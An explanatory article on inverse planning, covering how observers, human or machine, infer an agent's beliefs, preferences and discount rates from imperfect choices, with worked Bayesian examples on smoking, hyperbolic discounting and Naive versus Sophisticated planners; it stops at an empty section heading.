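# Inferring beliefs, preferences and discount rates from imperfect choices, and how people make the same inferences

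## What choices can reveal about an agent

Inverse planning infers what an agent, which can be a person or a program, believes and wants from what it does. It reverses the process of planning actions from beliefs and wants, working back from the actions to the planner that would have produced them. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all use versions of the method, and all face the problem that real agents choose imperfectly.

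Predicting what a person will do is easy to confuse with knowing what the person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difference with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will be right nearly every day. But if the model predicts this by assuming that the person prefers smoking to not smoking, it is wrong about what they value, and more correct predictions will never reveal the mistake.

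Most American smokers want to quit, but few succeed in a given year. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024) estimated that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. That year, 53.3% tried and 8.8% succeeded. For 2024, ODPHP, the US government's disease-prevention office, put the age-adjusted success rate at 11.4%.

These are survey answers, and people may tell an interviewer whatever sounds respectable, a limitation that VanFrank and colleagues acknowledge. But trying to quit is also a choice, and an unpleasant one, so anyone who counts each cigarette as evidence of what the smoker wants should also count the attempts to quit.

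In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "rational addiction" model, smokers foresee all the consequences of the habit and judge it worthwhile. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) tested whether smokers look ahead, using American birth records that note how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell after a state enacted a cigarette tax rise but before the rise took effect, so smokers do look ahead. Gruber and Köszegi then built a second model, in which smokers also look ahead but fail to stick to their own plans, and they could not distinguish the two models with their data. Under the first model, a cigarette tax should reflect only the harm smokers do to others. Under the second, it should also reflect the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack, and the best tax can be at least a dollar a pack higher.

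### What an observer has to infer

A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true, such as that the café on the corner is open. Models usually represent it as a probability, since people are often only fairly sure. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, and a *utility function* assigns numbers to them to show how much better one is than another. The *discount rate* is how fast an outcome loses weight as it moves further into the future; someone who takes $50 today over $60 next week discounts steeply. In hyperbolic discounting, a well-known pattern, the weight drops quickly at first and then levels off, so a person can sincerely plan to skip tomorrow's cigarette and then smoke it when the time comes.

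An observer has to infer an agent's beliefs and preferences together, because a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. In *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans (2015) distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones, which are roughly those they would have if they knew the facts. Someone who orders a dish without knowing that it contains an allergen has an actual preference for it but not an informed one.

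A *bounded agent* is one whose choices fall short of the best because its knowledge, self-control, memory or planning is limited. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Such limits cause systematic errors, so the smoker's mistakes lean towards smoking rather than being random.

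### From a choice back to a preference

The inference takes three steps. The observer starts with a model of how an agent chooses: for every kind of agent under consideration, it must give the probability of each possible action. The usual model is *softmax choice*, under which better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible. With two options A and B, whose utilities are U(A) and U(B), the probability of choosing A is

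P(A) = exp(αU(A)) / (exp(αU(A)) + exp(αU(B)))

The noise parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Despite its name, a higher α means less noise. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the best option. When an action has later consequences, expected utility replaces U. This is the total utility the agent would gain from then on, averaged over what might happen.

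Randomness in an agent's choices has two possible explanations. The agent may sometimes choose a worse option by mistake. Alternatively, the agent may always choose the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it the best. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) describes this second explanation, which comes from econometrics. If the hidden parts of each option's value follow a Gumbel distribution, a type of bell-shaped curve, the observer's predictions take the softmax form, the same formula as under the first explanation.

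Next come the *prior* probabilities, which say how plausible each kind of agent is before the observer has seen any choices. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(agent | choices) ∝ P(choices | agent) × P(agent)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate agent given the choices.

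Suppose a colleague eats in a canteen that serves soup and salad. The observer knows that the colleague values one of them at 1 and the other at 0, has no idea which, and so gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. Let α be 1. A soup-lover then picks soup with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 0.73, and a salad-lover picks it with probability 0.27. On Monday the colleague has soup. The posterior for soup-lover is

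(0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

Soup again on Tuesday raises the observer's probability that the chooser prefers soup from 0.73 to 0.88. Salad on Wednesday brings it back to 0.73, because each soup multiplies the odds by 2.72 and each salad divides them by the same amount. How much a choice reveals depends on α, which represents how reliable the observer thinks the chooser is. If α were 3, Monday's soup alone would have raised the probability to 0.95. If α were 0, the observer would learn nothing from any number of choices.

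### Where the method came from

In machine learning, this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which is another name for a utility function, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from behaviour that is already optimal. They wanted to get a program to learn a task from an expert's example and to discover what a natural system is optimising.

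Ng and Russell also found that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has remained in the field ever since. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to prefer the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability distribution over reward functions, which is the Bayesian step described above.

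Psychologists used the same mathematics to study how people read each other's behaviour so easily. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that onlookers interpret behaviour by inverting a mental model of a rational agent. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, called this inverse planning. The fullest early test is by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*.

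Sixteen people watched a dot, which the experimenters described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. In some mazes the wall had a gap. If the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people correctly rated the goal just beyond the gap as less likely, because an alien heading there would have taken the shortcut.

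Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several models. A model in which the alien has one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, and a model in which it can occasionally change its goal correlated at 0.97. A crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well at 0.96. The rule went wrong mainly on a small group of trials where the latest steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. In a second experiment, participants judged which goal the alien had earlier on its path. The correlations there were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model, 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the crude rule.

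People seem to reason about the agent's whole path and the routes it passed up. The evidence comes from a few dozen participants at one university, who looked at mazes in which the alien knew where everything was. Baker and colleagues left the study of false beliefs for later work.

### Why noise is a poor explanation of a habit

Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. The fixed-goal model can't represent either explanation, so it can only account for the turn as erratic behaviour, by lowering its noise parameter (lower values mean more noise). In general, when a model leaves out the right explanation for an action, the action has to be treated as noise. This happened in the first maze experiment, where the fixed-goal model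 needed a noise parameter of 0.5 to match people's ratings, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model.

The inference goes further wrong with the smoker. In a softmax model of a choice between two options, the worse one always has a probability below one half when α is above 0, and each error is independent of the last. Over many repeated choices, the model therefore implies that the agent prefers whatever it chooses most often. This assumption suits typing errors but not a craving, which pushes the same way every time. No value of α fixes the problem. A high α implies that smokers nearly always do what they prefer, and an α of 0 implies that they smoke on half of all occasions.

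In the canteen example, suppose one candidate values smoking at 1 and abstaining at 0, the other has the reverse values, and α is still 1. Each cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of the contented smoker by 2.72, so ten cigarettes on ten occasions raise them from even to about 22,000 to 1. More data like this would make the observer more certain of a conclusion that may be false.

Suppose the observer also considers a third candidate, the tempted smoker, who prefers to abstain but whose craving reverses that ranking at the moment of choice. This person smokes exactly as often as the contented smoker. If all three candidates started out equally probable, then after the ten cigarettes the contented and the tempted smoker each have a probability of almost exactly one half. The observer is rightly less certain than before, and needs to see other kinds of choices to tell the two apart. If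 a tempted smoker buys nicotine patches in a given year with probability 0.2 and a contented one with probability 0.01, a single purchase moves the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of temptation.

Evans and colleagues include false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in their model of the agent, and infer both jointly with the agent's preferences.

One concern is that a rich enough model can explain any behaviour. Baker and colleagues faced this problem with errands, because any path is efficient if the walker is assumed to have enough hidden stops along it. Bayes' rule offers some protection, since complicated explanations start with lower priors and must fit the behaviour much better to overcome them. One detour on the way home is probably nothing, while the same detour from three different starting points probably means the walker is visiting a shop. But this protection works only if the explanations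 predict different data, and for Gruber and Köszegi's smoking records the predictions did not differ enough.

### Two uses of the same mathematics

Inverse planning can be used to learn what somebody wants, in order to recommend a film, set a tax or build a machine that helps. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues argue for inferring preferences rather than simply copying behaviour, because preferences are the lasting cause of behaviour and carry over to situations in which nobody has yet watched the person choose. For example, a program that copied a smoker would buy cigarettes, which a program that understood the smoker's preferences might not do.

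The other use is to describe how people make inferences about one another. Lucas and colleagues applied softmax choice and Bayes' rule to an earlier experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. Red discs made up all the toys in the box for some children, half for others, and 18% for the rest. The experimenter then asked each child to pick the toy the puppet liked, and repeated the procedure with new toys. On average, the children chose the kind of toy the puppet had taken 0.96 times out of two when it was the only kind in the box, 1.29 times when it made up half, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%. They understood that taking red discs from a box of only red discs is weak evidence of a preference for them. The model makes much the same prediction with almost no tuning.

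These uses are judged by different standards. A model of what someone wants should match that person's values, which nobody observes directly, while a model of how people read one another should match the onlookers' judgements, including the mistaken ones. Evans and colleagues check their algorithm's inferences about preferences against the judgements of human subjects, on the assumption that people are expert at reading preferences in simple, familiar settings. That assumption is reasonable for a walk to lunch. But if everyone who watches the smoker light up wrongly concludes that she must enjoy it, a model that agrees with them captures their judgements accurately but gets her preferences wrong.

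## Writing a model of a misinformed and impatient planner

An observer who wants to consider ignorant or impatient agents needs a model of how they plan that is precise enough to calculate what they would do. To build one, Evans and colleagues start with an agent that knows everything relevant and cares equally about all times, then make it impatient, then let it be wrong about the world. Their running example is a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch.

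### Expected utility as a recursion

The agent is in some *state*, s, which in the lunch example is its position on the grid. It takes an *action*, a, such as a step north. The utility function U(s, a) gives the utility of taking that action in that state, perhaps −0.1 for a step and 10 for eating something good. The *transition function* T(s, a) gives the next state, s′. The next state can be random, since a person who tries to go north on icy ground may end up going east.

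A step towards a restaurant is worth very little in itself, and nearly all its value lies in what it leads to. The expected utility of an action, EU, therefore adds the future to the present:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the agent's action in the next state, and E means an average over the possible next states and the actions the agent might take there. The formula is a *recursion* because EU appears on both sides. To value one step, the agent has to value the next, and so on until it reaches a final state, such as the end of the meal, where there is nothing more to add.

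The agent then applies the softmax rule to these expected utilities:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(αEU(s, a))

C(a; s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and α is the noise parameter. C also appears in the recursion, because the next action a′ is drawn from C. The agent must therefore predict its later actions to value its current one. An agent whose preferences never change with time predicts them correctly, but an impatient agent may not.

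Randomness now enters through both T and α, which affect behaviour differently. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2017), an online book that develops the same kind of model, describes a hiker who can reach a peak by a short path above a steep drop or by a long way round. Randomness in T changes her plan: she takes the short path when the ground is dry, but goes the long way when it is wet and she has a one-in-ten chance of sliding sideways at each step. Randomness in her own choices, set by α, hardly affects her plan, because a softmax agent makes serious errors, such as walking off a cliff, less often than minor ones, such as dawdling on a safe street.

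### Three ways to discount the future

So far, a good lunch next month counts for as much as a good lunch today. To make the agent impatient, a modeller multiplies each utility by a weight that depends on the delay d before it arrives. There are three common choices of weight:

- Exponential discounting uses δ^d, with δ between 0 and 1, so each extra day of delay removes the same fraction of the value.
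- Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1 + kd). The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and k = 0 means no discounting at all.
- Quasi-hyperbolic or *beta-delta* discounting uses 1 for the present and βδ^d for everything later. A β below 1 marks down everything that isn't happening now.

In the usual example, many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Most prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, although the wait between payments is still one day. Some of them switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. The table gives the present value of each payment under the three rules, treating dollars as utility.

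| Discounting | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 100 | 104.5 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 55 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 100 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

The exponential agent waits for the $110 both times. If δ were below about 0.91, it would take the $100 both times. No δ makes it take the $100 one time and wait for the $110 the other, because the later payment is always worth 1.1δ times the earlier one, however far off both payments are.

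The hyperbolic agent does give the mixed answer. With k = 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, while delaying it from day 30 to day 31 lowers its weight by only about 3%. The agent is indifferent between the two payments when the $100 is nine days away, and prefers the $100 when it is closer. Setting k to 1 keeps the arithmetic easy but makes the discounting very steep, so the agent values $100 in a month at about $3. Any k above 0.1 gives the same pair of choices.

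The main argument for exponential discounting is that it is coherent, because an exponential agent never drops a plan unless it learns something new. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* connect this to an axiom called stationarity, under which postponing two options by the same amount never changes which one the agent prefers. The preferences in the $100 question violate this axiom. The online book notes that Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that every other smooth discount function leads to preference reversals. Exponential weights also keep total utility finite over an endless future.

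Exponential discounting, though, can't describe how people treat both short and long delays. Laibson (2022) illustrates this with two rates in *Intertemporal Choice Introduction*. Someone who discounts by 1% a day values 100 units of utility a year from now at about 2.6, and 100 units ten years from now at practically nothing. At a more sensible 5% a year, they value 100 units tomorrow at 99.99, so they have almost no reason to prefer today.

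Hyperbolic discounting fits both patterns with one number, k. The online book uses it because it is simple and well studied, and notes that a modeller could substitute another function. Beta-delta discounting needs two numbers, but they separate present bias (β) from long-run patience (δ), and the algebra is much easier. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) used it in *Doing It Now or Later*, and Akagi and Kurashima (2025) still derive results from it in *Delta Matters*. Its weakness is that the modeller has to decide how long "now" lasts, because the formula doesn't specify it. Laibson suggests a β of 2/3 with a δ near 1 when the period is a day.

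The $100 question isn't very good evidence that people discount in any of these ways. People don't have to spend money on the day they get it, so someone who can save and borrow should compare the offer with the interest rate, however impatient they are for things like lunch. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, explain that such choices directly measure the return people demand on a payment, and that inferring a discount function for utility takes further assumptions. In practice, Laibson says, the choices don't seem to match interest rates either. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, found that simple rules of thumb explain the choices better than delay discounting does.

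Food is a better test, because people normally eat it when they get it. Laibson cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which an overwhelming majority of people picked a healthy snack for the following week, but an overwhelming majority picked an unhealthy one when choosing for right away. This supports a bias towards the present, though it doesn't settle whether the discount curve is a hyperbola or a single drop. Laibson also mentions that people may act short-sightedly because they care about the future but can't see it clearly, and so respond too weakly to it. A modeller would then have to change the agent's beliefs about the future rather than its discount rate.

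### What the agent expects its later self to do

Evans and colleagues put the hyperbolic weight into the recursion by keeping track of the delay:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The choice rule also depends on the delay d, and becomes C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(αEU(s, a, d)). The delay is 0 when the agent actually acts and goes up by one with each step it imagines, so a meal five steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + 5k).

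The formula still needs a way to pick a′, the action that the agent expects to take next. Here the two kinds of hyperbolic agent part company:

- Naive: a′ is a draw from C(s′, d + 1)
- Sophisticated: a′ is a draw from C(s′, 0)

Nothing else in the recursion changes. Both agents still discount future meals by their delay from the present. But when the Naive agent predicts a later choice, it assumes its later self will judge the options from the same distance as it does today. The Sophisticated agent sets d to 0 for that choice, so it imagines a later self for whom the doughnut is immediately available. Since d will be 0 when the choice is made, the Sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. The Naive agent predicts wrongly whenever getting closer to the options changes how it ranks them. If k is 0, delay doesn't affect value and the two agents are the same.

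O'Donoghue and Rabin show that sophistication can hurt as well as help. In one of their examples, a viewer has a coupon for one film and can use it this Saturday or on any of the next three. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the viewer has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A patient viewer would wait for the last film.

The Naive viewer plans to do the same, because half of 13 is 6.5, which beats both 3 and 5. On the third Saturday the film is worth 8, which beats 6.5, so the viewer gives in. The Sophisticated viewer reasons backwards and sees that they would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, the choice would therefore be between 5 now and half of 8 later, and they would take the 5. Today's choice is then between 3 now and half of 5 later, so they use the coupon on the mediocre film.

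O'Donoghue and Rabin then consider an unpleasant task. The same person has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. A patient person writes it on the first Saturday. The Naive person puts it off every week and misses the best film. The Sophisticated person sees that a report left until the third Saturday would slip to the fourth, and writes it on the second. Foresight helps with an unpleasant task because the person can see what delay will lead to, but it can make people take a treat early because they expect to give in later anyway.

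Real people seem to fall between the two extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics, which restrict people's later choices and would be pointless to anyone who expected to keep to their plans. They also point to people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. Laibson adds that people rarely pay for restrictions on themselves, with a few exceptions such as website blockers, and describes a *partially naive* person who expects some future weakness but underestimates it. Evans and colleagues allow only the two extremes, but a modeller could add intermediate cases by giving the imagined later self a smaller k than the real one.

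### A walk to lunch in numbers

In the example from Evans and colleagues, Alice is Naive and Beth is Sophisticated, but they have similar preferences. Their neighbourhood has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch, D1, is close to the starting point, and the other, D2, is beside the direct road to the café. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival, for the taste, and another a step later, for how the person feels afterwards. Doughnuts are tempting because the pleasure comes before the unpleasant after-effects.

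The numbers below are illustrative, and Evans and colleagues do not use them. A doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 4. The café gives 2 and then 16, for a total of 18. D1 is two steps away. The short route passes D2 at step 3 and reaches the café at step 5. The long route leaves the short one after the first step, avoids D2 and reaches the café at step 7. Suppose that k is 1, walking costs nothing, nobody turns back, and α is so high that the walkers practically always take the option they value most. From the starting point, the values are:

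| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at D1 | 10/3 − 6/4 | 1.83 |
| Doughnut at D2 | 10/4 − 6/5 | 1.30 |
| Café by the short route | 2/6 + 16/7 | 2.62 |
| Café by the long route | 2/8 + 16/9 | 2.03 |

Alice sets out for the café by the short route, which has the highest value, and expects to get there. The values change as she walks:

| Steps taken | Café by the short route | Doughnut at D2 |
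|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 7.00 |

One step from D2 she still prefers the café. At the door the doughnut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café is worth 2/3 + 16/4 = 4.67, so she goes in. She has walked past one doughnut shop and then eaten the same doughnut at another, which makes no sense as a plan for getting a doughnut or for reaching the café.

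Beth does the calculation for D2's door before she leaves, and sees that she would go in. The short route would therefore get her a doughnut worth 1.30 instead of the café at 2.62. The long route is the best remaining option at 2.03, so she takes it. If the long route didn't exist, she would go straight to D1, like the cinema-goer who uses the coupon on the first Saturday. If the café's later benefit were 26 instead of 16, the café would be worth 7.17 at D2's door, and Beth would take the short route, knowing that she could resist.

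An exponential discounter would follow neither path, except through noise. For any δ below 1, it prefers D1 to D2 and the short route to the café to the long one, because each gives the same reward sooner. With these utilities, it goes to D1 if δ is below about 0.74 and takes the short route to the café if δ is higher. At δ = 1 the two routes to the café are equally good, and any penalty for walking makes the short one better.

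Beta-delta discounting can produce both paths. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the doughnut is worth 7.6 at D2's door and the café 7.2, so Alice gives in and Beth goes round. But the two kinds of discounting differ in where Beth has to turn off, because hyperbolic discounting makes the doughnut more tempting as she gets closer, while beta-delta discounting makes it tempting only at the door. Suppose the long route branched off after the second step, one step before D2. With hyperbolic discounting, Beth would value the doughnut at 3.00 there and the long route at 2.62, so she would go on to D2. Foreseeing this, she would go to D1 from the start. With beta-delta discounting, neither meal is immediate at the fork, so the doughnut is worth 1.6 to her there and the café 7.2, and she takes the long route.

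Discounting also shrinks the gaps between distant values, so an agent with a fixed α chooses more randomly between distant options. With α = 1, the gap of 2.33 at D2's door makes Alice buy the doughnut with probability 0.91. At the starting point, the café's value exceeds D1's by only 0.79, and a gap of that size would give the café a probability of 0.69.

### A false belief about a noodle shop

Alice and Beth know which restaurants are open. To model someone who doesn't, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with a belief, p(s), which gives a probability to each possible state. When the agent makes an observation, o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

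p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s)

The term p(o | s) is the probability of seeing o if the state is s. Suppose Carla is 90% sure a noodle shop is open, then notices from a distance that its window is dark. If an open shop has a dark window one time in five and a closed shop always does, her confidence falls to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1), or 64%. A sign on the door saying "closed" would reduce it to zero.

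Expected utility now also averages over the states the agent thinks possible. The recursion includes what the agent might observe later and what it would then do, so an agent can set out for a shop with a plan for what to do if the shop is closed.

Suppose the noodle shop is at step 3 of the long route, and is in fact closed. Carla doesn't discount at all. She values noodles at 20, the café at 18 and a doughnut at 4, and each step costs her 0.1. The short route to the café is worth 18 − 0.5 = 17.5 to her. If she sets out for the noodle shop, she gets 20 − 0.3 = 19.7 if it is open. If it is closed, she carries on to the café and gets 18 − 0.7 = 17.3. With 90% confidence, the plan is worth

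0.9 × 19.7 + 0.1 × 17.3 = 19.46

So she takes the long route, finds the shop closed and eats at the café. She would have gone that way even if she had seen the dark window at the fork, because the detour is worth making whenever the chance that the shop is open exceeds one in twelve. If she had known it was closed, she would have taken the short route.

Carla took the same route as Beth. Beth went round because she knew herself well, and Carla went round because she was wrong about a shop. Someone who sees only the route has at least these two explanations to consider.

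Carla starts out misinformed, but she updates her beliefs correctly on what she observes. In this model a false belief lasts only until the agent sees something that contradicts it, which limits how much bad behaviour false beliefs can explain. The online book discusses a smoker called Fred, who knows the health risks, has tried to quit several times and has learned from experience what cravings are like. In the model, a craving could convince him for a few minutes that smoking is a good idea only if he observed something that changed his belief. The book argues that a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him any information about the world. A craving is arguably evidence that the next cigarette will feel good, but Fred already knew that when he decided to quit.

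The full model describes an agent by its initial belief p(s), utility function U, discount constant k, noise parameter α, and type, which is Naive, Sophisticated or non-discounting.

### The agent as a program

Evans and colleagues write their agents in WebPPL, a *probabilistic programming language*. Programs in such a language can make random choices, and the language provides general methods for computing the probability of each result. The model consists mainly of two functions, which call each other until the imagined walk ends. The function `agent` calls `expUtility` to compute the expected utility of each possible action, then weights the action by the exponential of α times that utility, which is the softmax rule. The function `expUtility` adds the discounted utility of the action to the expected utility of what follows, and calls `agent` to predict the agent's next action.

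The simplified program for a Naive agent without false beliefs is about two dozen lines long. In it, `expUtility` predicts the next action by calling `agent(nextState, delay+1)`. Changing `delay+1` to `0` in that call makes the agent Sophisticated. To try beta-delta discounting, a researcher only has to replace `1/(1 + k*delay)`.

Given the actions, the language's inference methods can use the same program to search for the preferences, beliefs and discount constants that make those actions probable. Without such a language, a researcher who modeled a new bias might also have to invent a method for inferring it.

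Planning this way takes a lot of computation. The online book illustrates this with an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step left, step right or stay put. Ten moves allow 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, and a program that simply follows the recursion explores them all. Many sequences reach the same position at the same time, though, so a program that stores and reuses its answers only has to choose a move for 100 combinations of position and time remaining. Adding beliefs increases the computation, because the agent then needs a plan for every belief it might come to hold as well as every position it might reach. People can't do all this planning, so a realistic model may have to limit how far ahead its agent looks.

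Programs are good at predicting what a particular agent will do on a particular map, but less good at proving what holds on every map. *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, represents a task as a network of points joined by one-way links, each with a cost. A Naive beta-delta agent crosses the network, choosing its route again at each point. In the paper's first example, with β = 0.5, the agent changes its path halfway and reaches the goal at a total cost of 26, although a route with a total cost of 20 was available.

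Because the model is so simple, they can prove results about all such networks. For example, any network in which present bias makes the agent spend vastly more effort than it needs to must contain a large version of one particular trap, in which finishing tomorrow always looks better than finishing today. Their agent always knows the network and never foresees its own present bias, so the model describes Alice but not Beth or Carla.

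## Working back from choices to an agent

An observer who sees only the route that Beth and Carla share can still calculate how probable that route would be for each kind of agent, and use those probabilities to compare the explanations.

### The steps of the inference

The observer first lists the unknowns. Evans and colleagues write the five traits in their full model as a single symbol, θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α), where Y is the agent's type. Each θ fully describes one possible agent. One might be a Naive agent with k = 1 and α = 2 who values the café at 18 and a doughnut at 4, and is 90% sure that the noodle shop is open.

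Each candidate then needs a prior. Evans and colleagues treat the components as independent and give each a uniform prior, so every value within a chosen range starts out equally probable. The choice of ranges still affects the inference. A value outside its range has a prior of zero, which no amount of data can raise, and a range that includes very low values of α gives some prior probability to erratic agents.

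The likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions. If a candidate would take the three steps of a walk with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the walk has a likelihood of 0.36. In symbols, the posterior is

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ C(aᵢ; sᵢ, bᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply over all the steps", and aᵢ, sᵢ and bᵢ are the agent's action, position and belief at step i. The observer has to update the belief along the way. When a candidate like Carla reaches the noodle shop and finds it closed, the later factors must use what she now knows. The delay d doesn't appear, because, as the online book on modeling agents explains, it matters only inside the agent's own simulation of its future.

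A long walk has a tiny likelihood under every candidate, but only the ratios between candidates affect the result. The observer rescales the products to add up to 1. This gives the *joint posterior*, which assigns a probability to every combination of traits. To find the probability of a single trait, such as being Naive, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that have it.

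### Two choices about money

Suppose someone takes €20 today over €30 in 10 days, but takes €30 in 40 days over €20 in 30 days. The observer considers three candidates with equal priors, and treats euros as utility. The first discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per day. The other two discount exponentially: for the impatient one, a payment loses half its value with every 10 days of delay, while for the patient one it keeps 90%. All three have α = 0.5 per euro, so they pick an option worth €2 more than the alternative with probability 0.73. They value the payments as follows:

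| Candidate | €20 today | €30 in 10 days | €20 in 30 days | €30 in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 20 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Impatient exponential | 20 | 15 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Patient exponential | 20 | 27 | 14.58 | 19.68 |

For the hyperbolic candidate, the €20 today is worth 5 more than the €30, so it takes the €20 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 5)) = 0.924. In the second choice the €30 is ahead by 1, which gives a probability of 0.622. The product is 0.575. The same calculation for the others gives:

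| Candidate | First choice | Second choice | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0.924 | 0.622 | 0.575 | 0.58 |
| Impatient exponential | 0.924 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.39 |
| Patient exponential | 0.029 | 0.928 | 0.027 | 0.03 |

The first choice nearly eliminates the patient candidate, which would have had to make a €7 mistake. It can't separate the other two, because both value €30 in 10 days at €15. The second choice separates them only weakly. No exponential discounter could make both choices without noise, but with noise the impatient one makes the second choice 42% of the time, because discounting has shrunk both payments to around €2 and the mistake costs it only 63 cents.

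One pair of choices therefore gives odds of 1.47 to 1 in favour of the hyperbolic candidate over the impatient exponential one. Seeing the same pair five times raises the odds to 1.47⁵, or about 6.9 to 1, and the hyperbolic candidate's posterior probability to 0.87. This assumes the person makes a fresh decision each time. If they remember their first answers and repeat them for consistency, the next four pairs add very little evidence.

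The observer loses information by keeping only the most probable candidate. Suppose the observer wants to predict, after the first pair, whether the person will take €30 in 20 days over €20 in 10 days. Under the hyperbolic candidate, both options are worth €10 now, so the person takes the €30 with probability 0.50. The probability is 0.22 under the impatient exponential candidate and 0.96 under the patient one. Averaging these probabilities with posterior weights gives a prediction of 0.40, while the hyperbolic candidate, which is the most probable, gives 0.50 alone.

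So far the observer has known how noisy the person is. Suppose instead that α could be 0.1, 0.5 or 2, with equal priors. There are now nine candidates, and the same two choices give this joint posterior:

| Candidate | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Impatient exponential | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Patient exponential | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

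The most probable candidate, a hyperbolic discounter with α = 2, has a probability of only 0.30. The probability of the patient exponential discounter has risen back from 0.03 to 0.08, almost entirely in the noisiest column, so if this person is patient, they are almost certainly erratic too. The totals for each trait don't show that link, which is one reason to keep the whole table. The answer also depends on how much noise the observer allows for. Ruling out α = 0.1 beforehand would raise the hyperbolic total from 0.61 to 0.69.

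### Trying every agent on a grid

Utilities, beliefs, k and α can each take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible agents. Evans and colleagues replace each range with a grid of separate values and compute the posterior for every combination. They save computation with dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results and reuses them. The resulting posterior is exact for the agents on the grid but only approximates the posterior over the continuous ranges.

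The method is simple and tests every candidate on the grid, however odd. But each new unknown multiplies the number of candidates. Suppose there are three kinds of restaurant, each with one utility on arrival and another a step later. Together with k, α and the agent's confidence that the noodle shop is open, that makes nine unknowns. With ten values for each, the observer has a billion candidates to try for each discounting type, and has to work out a plan for every one. Doubling the number of values per unknown would multiply the total by 512. Dynamic programming reduces the computation needed for planning but not the number of candidates, so larger problems need approximations such as particle filters, which track a limited sample of candidates.

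### Work left until the last day

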